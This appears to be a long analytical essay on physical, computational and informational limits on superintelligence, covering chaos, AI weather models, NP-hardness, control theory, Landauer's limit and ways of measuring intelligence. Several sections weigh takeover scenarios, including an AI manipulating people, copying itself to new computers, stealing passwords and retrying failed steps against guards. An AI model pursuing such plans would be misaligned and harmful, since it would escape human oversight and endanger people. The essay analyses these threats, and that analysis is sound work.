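AI forecasting models learn from about 40 years of past weather and now beat the best physics-based simulations on many measures. Earlier researchers had doubted that this was possible, and by one estimate, forecasting from past data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate was for forecasting by finding a past day that closely resembles today, whereas neural networks learn general rules for how weather changes. This is a good reason to be careful about claims that chaos makes a task impossible, since the obstacle may apply to only one method.

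Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They repeatedly adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions for past dates until its output matched the weather of the following weeks as closely as possible. For 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%. For 61 of those times, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather, and the output remained useful for 27.5 days.

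Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the right starting conditions, so these were not forecasts. The results might show that a month-long forecast is possible for someone who could measure the atmosphere well enough. But the adjusted starting conditions might instead have compensated for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement at four days was 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

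Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), makes the second explanation more plausible. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, which reduced its error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. A close fit to past weather therefore doesn't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. When they accepted changes to the starting conditions only if Pangu-Weather's forecasts improved too, those changes reduced errors by just 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather. They now say they are uncertain whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit.

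Another problem is that AI weather models do not reproduce the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* found that four leading models, which each produce a range of possible forecasts, struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast events. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather that advance the forecast in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. With one-hour steps, small errors grew much faster, and forecasts were useful for only 2 days.

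They also trained models to work out past weather from present weather. This should be almost impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past, yet one model remained accurate up to 6.5 days back. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that AI models learn a smoother version of the atmosphere, which helps them predict large patterns. If so, GraphCast's ability to follow the atmosphere for a month doesn't show that the real atmosphere is predictable for that long.

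The two-week limit is therefore still a reasonable working figure, though nobody has proved it. Even if the limit were a month, a plan that depended on the weather on a particular day next year would be no more feasible.

### Brains and manipulation

A machine that could predict exactly how someone would react could try thousands of sentences on a simulated copy of that person, then say whichever worked best. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence that chaos would prevent this at least some of the time.

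The evidence for chaos is best in small parts of nervous systems. Experimenters have found signs of it in single neurons of several animals, including sea slugs and spiny lobsters. When a light flashes slowly, the retinas of salamanders and people respond the same way to each flash. Above 9 flashes a second, the response repeats only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15, it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, the neurons that process smells normally fire chaotically, but switch to a regular pattern when the animal meets a smell it has learned.

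Researchers disagree about whether scalp recordings of the whole brain's electrical activity show chaos or noise. The exception is an epileptic seizure, in which uncertainty about the brain's activity doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. If it doubles every 0.4 seconds, measuring the brain a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 8 seconds.

Chaos in the brain need not make behaviour unpredictable. RIKEN (2024), the Japanese research institute, describes a simulated network that works out where an object is. Which neuron fires varies irregularly, but the averages over time still carry useful information. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 20 people over 3 to 12 days. Their brain networks formed stable states that predicted behaviour, and moved chaotically through many configurations when the behaviour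 changed. On this evidence, it might be easier to predict what someone will do while absorbed in a task than what they will do afterwards.

AI Impacts infers that people may be harder to "hack" than some writers fear. If nobody can simulate a particular brain for more than a second or so, a machine can't search for the exact words that would make that person obey. This is a good argument that a machine couldn't control one person perfectly, but a weak argument that it couldn't manipulate people in ordinary ways. Chatbots have changed people's minds in experiments without simulating anyone's brain. A fraudster who emails a million employees will get 100 replies if one in 10,000 responds, and doesn't need to know in advance who will.

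### Markets and world events

Markets may be unpredictable for a different reason. AI Impacts suggests that markets are better described as "anti-inductive" than as chaotic, because traders profit from patterns in prices until the patterns disappear. A superintelligence could profit from a pattern nobody else had noticed, but its own trades would tend to remove it.

Forecasting contests give some idea of how predictable world events are. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in such contests, on ForecastBench. ForecastBench used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model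 scored 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that AI would match the superforecasters in about late 2026.

Neither score shows how much room for improvement is left. If the best possible information about an event gives it a probability p, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of

p(1 − p)

For events with a 10% chance, the best expected Brier score is 0.09. A score of 0.08 could therefore be close to the best possible on one set of questions and far from it on another. If AI overtakes the superforecasters, we will know that they fell short of the best possible score, but not by how much.

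### Why the argument can prove too much

People reached the Moon even though chaos is common, plans require predictions, and no one can predict chaotic systems for long. They found enough regularities to exploit and designed the mission around them. The argument that chaos prevents an intelligence from achieving much would also imply that people could never have reached the Moon.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that chaos alone makes a superintelligence safe. It is weaker against Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some skills have low limits and accept that many others can be improved a great deal. The two sides disagree about how many useful regularities people have yet to find. Chaos theory can't settle that, but the success of AI weather models suggests that old weather records held more of them than experts had expected.

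A planner can also choose a route that avoids the unpredictable steps. A general who can't forecast the weather for the day of an invasion can prepare to invade on any of several days and wait for a clear one. Moving people off an exposed coast can prevent hurricane deaths without anyone knowing where next year's storms will land. A more intelligent planner should be better at finding such routes, so the unpredictability of any one route may matter less to it than to us.

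### Controlling what nobody can predict

Controlling a chaotic system can be much easier than predicting it. Suppose the pinball player could measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre before every bounce and nudge it back towards the intended path. Each nudge would leave an error of at most a tenth of a millimetre, which the bounce would multiply by about five, to half a millimetre. Repeating this before every bounce could keep the ball within half a millimetre of its path for as long as the player continued, and no nudge would have to exceed a millimetre. Without nudges, the player could use the same measurement to predict only about three bounces.

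The physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a general method of this kind in 1990. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating paths, all of them unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. The system repeatedly comes close to each path and then moves away. The controller selects one of these paths, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes small changes to an adjustable quantity, such as a voltage, to keep the system there.

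In the simplest case, let xₙ be the state of the system on its nth round and x\* the point where the chosen path repeats. Near that point,

xₙ₊₁ − x\* = λ(xₙ − x\*) + b·uₙ

where λ is the factor by which the gap grows each round, uₙ is the controller's adjustment and b is the strength of its effect. Choosing uₙ = −λ(xₙ − x\*)/b makes the next gap zero. If the necessary adjustment is too large, the controller does nothing and waits for the system to come closer. When λ is 3 and b is 1, for example, a gap of 0.01 needs an adjustment of only 0.03.

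Experimenters have used the method to stabilise lasers, electrical circuits and chemical reactions. Chaos helps because it offers many paths to choose from. If a system already follows a stable path, a small adjustment changes that path only slightly. But *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* notes that noise can occasionally throw the system far from the chosen path, and the controller then has to wait for the system to return.

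Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, applied a similar idea to a model by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. A plot of the model's three variables looks like a butterfly's two wings. The state circles one wing for a while, then switches to the other at irregular times. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep it on one wing.

One simulation stood in for nature, and the controller observed it only through noisy measurements taken every eight steps. After each measurement, the controller ran three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the present state. If any of them switched wings, it compared a forecast that switched with one that didn't, and used the difference to decide how to nudge the simulated nature before the next measurement. Miyoshi and Sun could control the system with nudges smaller than 3% of the typical measurement error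 when the nudges were chosen this way, but nudges in random directions did little. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) reports that the state stayed on the chosen wing at least 80% of the time.

Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, prevented extreme events in a larger model, and *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) applies this approach to a simulated tropical cyclone. The real atmosphere is far harder to control. According to *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024), nobody had yet controlled severe weather in the real world. Doing so would require changing temperature or humidity in the right places, day after day, and even a small change to a storm may take more energy than anyone can deliver.

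AI Impacts points out that controlling a chaotic system requires acting faster than the errors grow, with inputs of the same kind as the disturbances being corrected. For a chaotic brain, this could mean several precise signals a second at particular places inside the skull, which no conversation can provide. Influencing someone's general opinions requires much less, since it doesn't matter which neurons fire along the way.

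### Which plans remain possible

AI Impacts describes a kind of story people tell about superintelligence. A machine in a sealed laboratory says something that makes its keeper use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with factories that can kill everyone. Chaos makes such a plan hopeless, because the machine would have to predict many conversations exactly, each depending on the one before, with no chance to correct its mistakes.

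A long plan is much more likely to succeed if the planner can see and correct failures along the way. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of success. If one failure ruins everything, the plan works only 12% of the time. If the planner can see each failure and try that step once more, with the same chance as before, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan 82%. A machine that earned money, copied itself to new computers or looked for allies could work this way, without knowing in advance which investments would make money or which allies would help.

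Retrying is harder against opponents. A failed attempt to steal a password may alert the people who guard it, making a second attempt much less likely to succeed. The machine also has to stay in contact with whatever it is steering, which would drift off course if the machine were disconnected for longer than its forecasts last. People can also add unpredictability on purpose. If guards choose the times of their rounds by rolling dice, no amount of intelligence will reveal tomorrow's schedule before they roll.

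## Computational, informational and physical limits

Forecasts of chaotic systems fail when forecasters can't measure the present precisely enough. Other questions would be unanswerable even with perfect measurements, because answering them takes more steps than any computer could carry out. A mind may also lack a fact that it can't work out by reasoning alone, and all thinking uses energy and time. These limits apply to every intelligence, but they would keep a superintelligence close to human performance only where people are already near them.

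### Worst-case hardness

Suppose a festival organiser has to answer yes or no to n questions, such as whether to book a certain band, and the answers together must satisfy a long list of conditions. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers, so if the only method is to try them all, each new question doubles the work. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so a computer a trillion times faster could handle only about 40 more questions in the same time.

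| Questions | Time at a billion combinations a second | Time on a computer a trillion times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 days | A millionth of a second |
| 60 | 37 years | A thousandth of a second |
| 90 | 39 billion years | 14 days |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 40 years |

A cleverer method might need far fewer steps. *Worst-case hardness* is how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the instances, when the best method is used on the hardest instances of each size. Computer scientists count a problem as tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the tractable yes-or-no problems. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a "yes" always has a proof that is quick to check. The organiser's problem is in NP because anyone can quickly check a finished programme against the conditions.

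A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The organiser's problem is NP-hard, and so are finding the shortest route through a list of cities and packing the most valuable load that a van can carry. If P and NP are different, as most specialists believe, no ordinary step-by-step method can solve every instance of these problems exactly in a tractable number of steps. Nobody had settled the question by late November 2026. A proof that P and NP differ would not show that the work must double with every added variable, because some slower growth also counts as intractable. It also would not automatically rule out fast methods that use random choices or quantum computers.

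### Questions with no general method

For some problems, no method always gives the right answer, however long it runs. In 1936, Alan Turing proved this for the problem of deciding whether a computer program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always decide correctly. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, such as whether a program ever prints a zero.

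Raye (2026), in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, goes too far in inferring that one superintelligence could predict another, or itself, only by simulating it. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but we can tell without running it that a program that only prints "hello" will stop. Engineers can also prove how a much larger program will behave if they write it with the proof in mind, and two machines that gained from being predictable to each other could be built in the same way. When a program's behaviour is hard to prove, simulation may not help either, since a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

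Raye also points out that almost all strings of digits have no description shorter than themselves, and concludes that a mind looking for compact laws of history or ecology will mostly fail. The mathematics is right, since fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. But an ordinary compression program shortens most English text by more than half, so the strings we meet in practice are very unlike most possible strings. How far history can be compressed depends on history itself and can't be inferred from the theorem.

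### Whether planning and design are too hard

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam used worst-case hardness to argue against an intelligence explosion. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, yet they can't simulate large molecules exactly. Naam suggested that designing minds might be similar. If the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence wanted, a machine twice as intelligent as its designers could design a machine only √2 times as intelligent as those designers, or about 70% as intelligent as itself.

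*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025), an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, extends the argument to everything a superintelligence might try. It argues that scheduling, routing and packing are hard for any computer, so natural problems would constrain a superintelligence in everything it tried, as they do us. The essay also proposes deliberately building barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do when they design codes.

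Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* breaks the objection into steps. The objection holds that most useful tasks are hard in this sense, and that anyone can solve a hard task only when it is small. It concludes that the best agent can handle only slightly larger tasks than its rivals, for slightly larger rewards that have only small consequences in the long run. Gwern disputes nearly every step, and answers Naam's example by noting that a machine can produce another that is 100% as intelligent as itself simply by making a copy.

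The main reply is that the worst cases may be rare. One planning program solved a standard satellite-scheduling problem with almost 20 million yes-or-no variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into that form. Exhaustive search would take trillions of years for just 100 variables. In practical problems, setting one variable often determines many others, and the program never had to change an earlier choice to find its plan.

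A nearly perfect answer is often good enough. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's towns and cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. Approximation doesn't always work so well. In one version of the organiser's problem, each condition requires at least one of three particular answers, so random answers satisfy seven-eighths of the conditions on average. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that if P and NP differ, no fast method can do noticeably better in the worst case, even when some set of answers satisfies every condition.

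People can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. For example, a warehouse robot that sees badly can follow barcodes on the floor. Naam's own example was protein folding, which can be exponentially hard to work out exactly, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins well by learning from known structures. Perhaps we should have expected the useful cases to be easier than the worst ones, because cells have to fold their proteins quickly to survive.

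The last reply is that people face the same limits. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems to defeat humanity; they would only need better rules of thumb than ours. The former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold once reassured mathematicians that some problems will always be hard for computers. In the same passage, he mentioned that computers had mastered chess and Go, which are at least as hard as the problems in NP when generalised to boards of any size. There is also no general method for deciding which mathematical statements are provable, but that did not prevent the AI proofs of 2026.

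Another chess result shows that a program can beat most people without a perfect solution. DeepMind trained a neural network on Stockfish's evaluations and had it choose moves without searching ahead. It reached a rating of about 2900 in fast games on the website Lichess, far above nearly every human player. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) treats the network's failure to match Stockfish as evidence that chess has no compact shortcut, which may be true.

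Gwern's reply based on speed is weaker than the others. If the number of steps grows as n³, a computer a trillion times faster can handle problems 10,000 times as large, but if the number doubles with each variable, it can handle only 40 more variables. A machine that had to rely on exhaustive search might therefore gain little from faster hardware.

Worst cases also stop being rare when an opponent chooses them. Quicksort, a common sorting method, is normally fast, but an attacker can feed it lists that make it extremely slow. Cryptographers design problems that are hard in almost every instance. We have good reasons, though no proof, to think that a superintelligence couldn't decode a well-encrypted message by computation alone. *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human ability.

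It might not need to break the encryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had often got round encryption by planting bugs in computers it intercepted in the post, stealing keys, and copying data where companies had left it unencrypted. Every other part of Pebblebed's barriers, including the people who hold the keys, would need to be as secure as the mathematics.

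Computational hardness therefore puts the limit on performance near the human level for some tasks, such as breaking good codes, where neither people nor a superintelligence could make much progress. For most planning and design, the evidence suggests that the limit is well above what people can do. Researchers keep finding better methods for the cases that arise in practice, and nothing in complexity theory implies that they have found the best ones.

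### How much a controller gains from information

A mind with unlimited computing power would still have to find out what state the world is in. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on what a controller can do with a given amount of information. They measured the controller's success by how much it reduced a system's *entropy*, which is the uncertainty about the system's state, measured in bits. A system with N equally likely states has an entropy of log₂ N bits.

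Suppose a light switch in another room is equally likely to be on or off, so its entropy is 1 bit. A controller can flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the switch, neither choice changes the odds, and the entropy stays at 1 bit. A controller that can see the switch can flip it only when it is off. The switch then always ends up on, so one bit of information has reduced its entropy by one bit, to zero.

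If the controller had a button that turns the switch on from either position, it could remove the same bit without looking. The theorem allows for this by adding what a blind controller can achieve:

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C)

Here ΔH is the fall in the system's entropy, X is its starting state and C is the controller's action. I(X; C) is the *mutual information* between X and C, or how much learning the action would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the starting state. ΔH_blind is the largest fall in entropy that any blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of mutual information therefore allows the controller to remove at most one additional bit of entropy beyond ΔH_blind.

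The proof groups the cases by the action taken. Within each group, a sighted controller does no better than a blind controller that always takes that action and faces only those cases, so entropy can fall by at most ΔH_blind. The only other gain comes from sorting the cases into groups, and it is at most I(X; C). As *Proof Explained* points out, ΔH_blind has to cover every possible starting distribution because the cases in a group can be distributed very differently from the full set.

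The theorem gives the minimum rate at which a controller must gather information to control a chaotic system. On the pinball table, each bounce multiplies a small error by about five, so a player who wants to hold the ball to a path must gather at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information before every bounce. A player who receives less than this will eventually lose control, however intelligently they use it.

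The result is limited because entropy measures only how spread out the possible states are. A robot that leaves a room in exactly the same mess every day reduces entropy as much as one that always tidies the room. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also leaves controllers with memory and controllers that learn for future work.

### How 50 bits can unlock a million

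The theorem seems to conflict with an example in which a little information produces a vast amount of optimisation. A control panel has a million switches, set in random positions and locked by a random 50-bit code. Anyone who enters the right code can set all the switches as they like, while a wrong code does nothing.

Someone who guesses the 50-bit code has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance, or about one in a quadrillion, of gaining control of the million switches, so guessing gives an average of about a billionth of a bit of optimisation. Someone who has read the code can put the switches in any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ arrangements, so 50 bits of observation have added almost a million bits of optimisation. One bit of observation can therefore add more than one bit of optimisation.

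The example and the theorem are consistent because they use different baselines. The example compares the person who knows the code with someone guessing a random code. The theorem compares that person with the best blind controller from *any* starting distribution, including one where the lock always has the same code and the blind controller always happens to enter it. That controller removes a million bits of entropy by setting every switch to "off".

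| Controller | Entropy removed |
|---|---|
| Blind, facing a random code | About a billionth of a bit |
| Blind, facing a code that always matches its guess | 1,000,000 bits |
| Has read the 50-bit code | 1,000,000 bits |
| Maximum allowed by the theorem with 50 bits of information | 1,000,050 bits |

The million bits were available from the start because somebody had built a panel that works for anyone who has the code. The 50 bits only gave access to them. Most of nature can't be controlled with a short code, but people have built many systems that can, including bank accounts, power grids and weapons. A theorem that limits the value of each bit is therefore little reassurance to anyone worried about a machine that learns a few important passwords.

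As with the lock that has a million possible codes, no amount of intelligence can work out the 50 bits if they are random and have left no traces.

### Why reasoning can't replace experiments

Scientists are often in the same position as someone facing a random code. Suppose people who take a certain vitamin live longer. The vitamin may lengthen their lives, or people who are already healthy may be more likely to take it. Both explanations can fit the same records perfectly, so more records of the same kind won't show which is right. A trial that assigns the vitamin by coin toss can, because the toss doesn't depend on who is healthy. Raye imagines a superintelligence sealed in a room with all the data humanity has ever collected, and concludes that it would have to leave the room to answer some questions about causes.

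*The Structure of Opacity* makes a similar point about medicine. Of about 11,000 known human diseases, only about 600 have an approved treatment. Much of the gap is unfinished science that a better mind could speed up. But a drug's effect depends on feedback throughout the whole body, and often the easiest way to learn it is to give people the drug and wait. The essay distinguishes questions like this from questions whose data no longer exist. A superintelligence might infer more than we can from a damaged manuscript, but it can't recover words that have left no trace.

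Intelligence can still greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples is infected, and a test on a mixture shows whether the infected sample is in it. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Testing a mixture of half the samples, then a mixture of half of whichever group contains the infected one, and so on, takes at most ten. No mind could guarantee finding the infected sample in nine, because each test has only two possible results, so nine tests can distinguish only 2⁹, or 512, possibilities.

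People already know the best method for this puzzle, but in most sciences nobody knows how many of our experiments a better mind could have skipped. The success of AI weather models suggests that existing data contain a good deal of information we haven't used.

A lack of information can limit a superintelligence to the human level, but only on particular questions. If nobody has measured something and it can't be inferred from anything else, the machine knows no more about it than we do. This constrains a machine in a sealed room much more than one with cameras, laboratories and people willing to run trials for it, though the second machine would still have to wait for the results.

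### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Gathering and processing information takes energy. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The reason is that the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, the difference between the two cases must survive somewhere else, and it usually ends up in the random motion of molecules.

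Present computers erase bits constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate discards the information about which pair it was. But in 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation without erasing bits, by using steps that it could run backwards. Such steps have no minimum energy requirement. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes this reversible computing as the only way to avoid Landauer's limit.

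Neither chips nor brains are close to the limit. The figures for chips below come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The figure for the brain is based on assumed values of 20 watts for its power use and 10¹⁵ signals a second across its synapses, the junctions between neurons.

| Event | Energy (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
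|---|---|---|
| Switching a gate in a chip | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One signal at a synapse | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | About 7 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | About 200 million |

A synapse may do much more than erase one bit, so the brain could be closer to the limit than this suggests. Raye thinks the evidence increasingly shows that human brains are near physical limits. Brains may be near the best that living cells can do, since cells also have to feed and repair themselves. Machines don't have that constraint.

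Engineers will probably reach other limits before Landauer's. A chip has to store bits reliably despite thermal noise, which may take 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy, and it has to charge the wires that carry its signals. Allowing for this, Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023, although the figure could easily be several times too high or too low. At the recent pace of doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach that efficiency in about 21 years. They could then do roughly 100 simple operations with the energy the brain uses for one signal at a synapse.

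### The speed of light and the ultimate laptop

The speed of light limits how large a computer can be and still work as a unit. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, completes 1.83 billion cycles a second, and light travels only 16 cm in one cycle. The parts of a large computer therefore have to do much of their work independently. The brain's fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 cm, roughly the length of a brain. Light covers 450 km in that time, so a machine 450 km across could pass messages from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

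The most generous limits come from quantum mechanics. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), considers a laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. A system with average energy E needs a certain minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, so it can perform at most

2E / πħ

operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If all the laptop's mass became usable energy, according to E = mc², the maximum would be about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the work among more processors wouldn't raise this, because each would have less energy and run more slowly.

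Lloyd doesn't expect anyone to build this laptop. Its contents would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and even if the laptop made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would require more power than the Sun gives off. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. For comparison, if each of the 80 billion transistors in an H100 switched once per cycle, together they would switch about 1.5 × 10²⁰ times a second.

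Heat would become a problem long before a one-kilogram machine reached 10⁴⁰ operations a second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would give off more than 150 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It would have to compute almost entirely reversibly, and nobody knows how to build a reversible computer on anything like that scale. An irreversible computer running on one kilowatt at room temperature can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second.

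Even this lower figure is far beyond present machines, so physics limits a superintelligence only far above the human range. Raye, who lists these limits at length, agrees that a superintelligence could achieve an extraordinary amount just by using existing computers well. The price of chips and electricity will restrict machines much sooner than the laws of physics will.

Even the best hardware that physics allows can be too slow to solve a hard enough problem. Suppose testing one key to an encrypted message takes 1,000 operations, and the code has no weakness that allows a shortcut. A computer that performs 10⁴⁰ operations a second could try every 128-bit key in about 34 seconds. Trying every 256-bit key would take it about 4 × 10³² years. A quantum search would be much faster but would probably still take millions of years. The laptop that resembles an explosion would need about 7 × 10²¹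 years to try every 256-bit key one by one.

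## Intelligence as many abilities rather than one quantity

Arguments about the limits of intelligence usually assume that we can tell which of two minds has more of it. Some critics reject this assumption because they hold that a mind has many separate abilities, so "more intelligent than a human" may not describe anything definite.

Suppose we score three minds out of ten on three abilities.

| | Mathematics | Persuasion | Planning |
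|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A and B both rank above C, because each is at least as good as C at everything and better at something, but neither A nor B ranks above the other. The objection is that one mind is above another only if it is at least as good on every item of the list and better on at least one. For any other pair, "more intelligent" is undefined. Yudkowsky came close to conceding this when he said he might have to settle for a partial ordering.

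A longer list of abilities makes it less likely that two minds can be ranked, if ranking one above the other requires it to be ahead on every ability. If two minds are equally likely to be ahead on each of n abilities, independently of the other abilities, the chance that one of them is ahead on all n is 2 × (½)ⁿ, or 1 in 512 for ten abilities.

### Kelly, Davis and Chollet

The technology writer Kevin Kelly takes the objection furthest, calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He expects AI to produce many unfamiliar kinds of mind, each better than us at some things and worse at others.

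A machine that did better than every person at every mental task would be smarter than humans even by the strict rule, so "meaningless" is too strong. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is close to this, since it requires a mind to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The definition needs a list of domains but not a single scale of intelligence. Whether anyone could build such a machine is a separate question, and Kelly's answer depends on a claim about trade-offs, discussed below.

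The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a narrower objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. Davis thinks Bostrom's forecast of a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence depends on treating intelligence as one quantity, though he expects Bostrom to call this only a simplification. Bostrom borrowed Yudkowsky's observation that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis agrees, but denies that AI must therefore cross the smaller gap faster. We know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares, so crossing it might take a long time.

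Davis also accused Bostrom of treating intelligence as potentially infinite. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* answers that Bostrom never wrote this. The correction is fair, but the point about Einstein would hold for a finite scale too.

The AI researcher François Chollet questions whether intelligence is in the brain at all. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary of his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which describes the brain as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks the environment now limits our intelligence more than the brain does, and that most human intelligence is stored in our civilisation. If he is right, a list of scores for a brain by itself would leave out most of human intelligence.

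These objections challenge different parts of the argument for domination. If Kelly is right, the idea of machines that exceed us in intelligence has no clear meaning. Davis's objection doesn't dispute that the idea is meaningful, but it removes a reason to expect such machines soon after human-level ones. If Chollet is right, even a very fast improvement in a machine's "brain" would matter less, because the machine's surroundings would still limit what it could do.

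### Whether one number can replace the list

Anyone can turn a list into a single number by weighting each ability and adding the scores. With equal weights, A and B tie at 19 points. If mathematics counts double, A leads by 28 to 24, and if persuasion counts double, B leads by 27 to 23. C comes last under any positive weights. The total is therefore reliable for pairs that the list already ranks, but the order of any other pair depends on the weights.

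Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no way of weighting different abilities in a measure of intelligence is better than all its rivals. One formula might give a machine an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different figure. People tend to favour weights that suit human abilities. We find it easy to learn a language, and hard to calculate a hundred digits of pi or sense electric fields in water, so we are inclined to count language learning as part of intelligence and leave out the other two.

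If every possible problem is given the same weight, every search method does equally well, according to the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose that three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a searcher wants to find a 1 in as few looks as possible. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. Whichever box the searcher opens first, it contains a 1 in four of the eight. If it contains a 0, each of the remaining boxes contains a 1 in two of the four cases left. All plans that never open the same box twice therefore do equally well.

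When all possible problems are weighted equally, almost all of them have no pattern. In a problem like that, finding a warm spot beside a radiator wouldn't help us predict the temperature a centimetre away. In a real room, nearby places have similar temperatures, so it helps to look for the warmest place near the warmest spot found so far. The theorems rule out a mind that is best at every conceivable problem, but they allow one mind to be far better than another at the problems that occur in our world.

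Legg and Hutter avoided the equal average by giving more weight to simpler problems when they turned their definition of intelligence into mathematics, as LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence* recounts. The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could generate, from a coin-guessing game to a simulated planet. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 30 bits. Environments with regular patterns tend to have shorter programs, which is why an agent that exploits patterns can score above average. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general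 method finds the shortest program.

The length of a program also depends on the *reference machine*, the computer that runs it. Moving from one machine to another requires a translation program of fixed length, so it can't change K by more than a fixed number of bits. Theorists often treat the choice of machine as a detail for this reason, but the weights are powers of two, so a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

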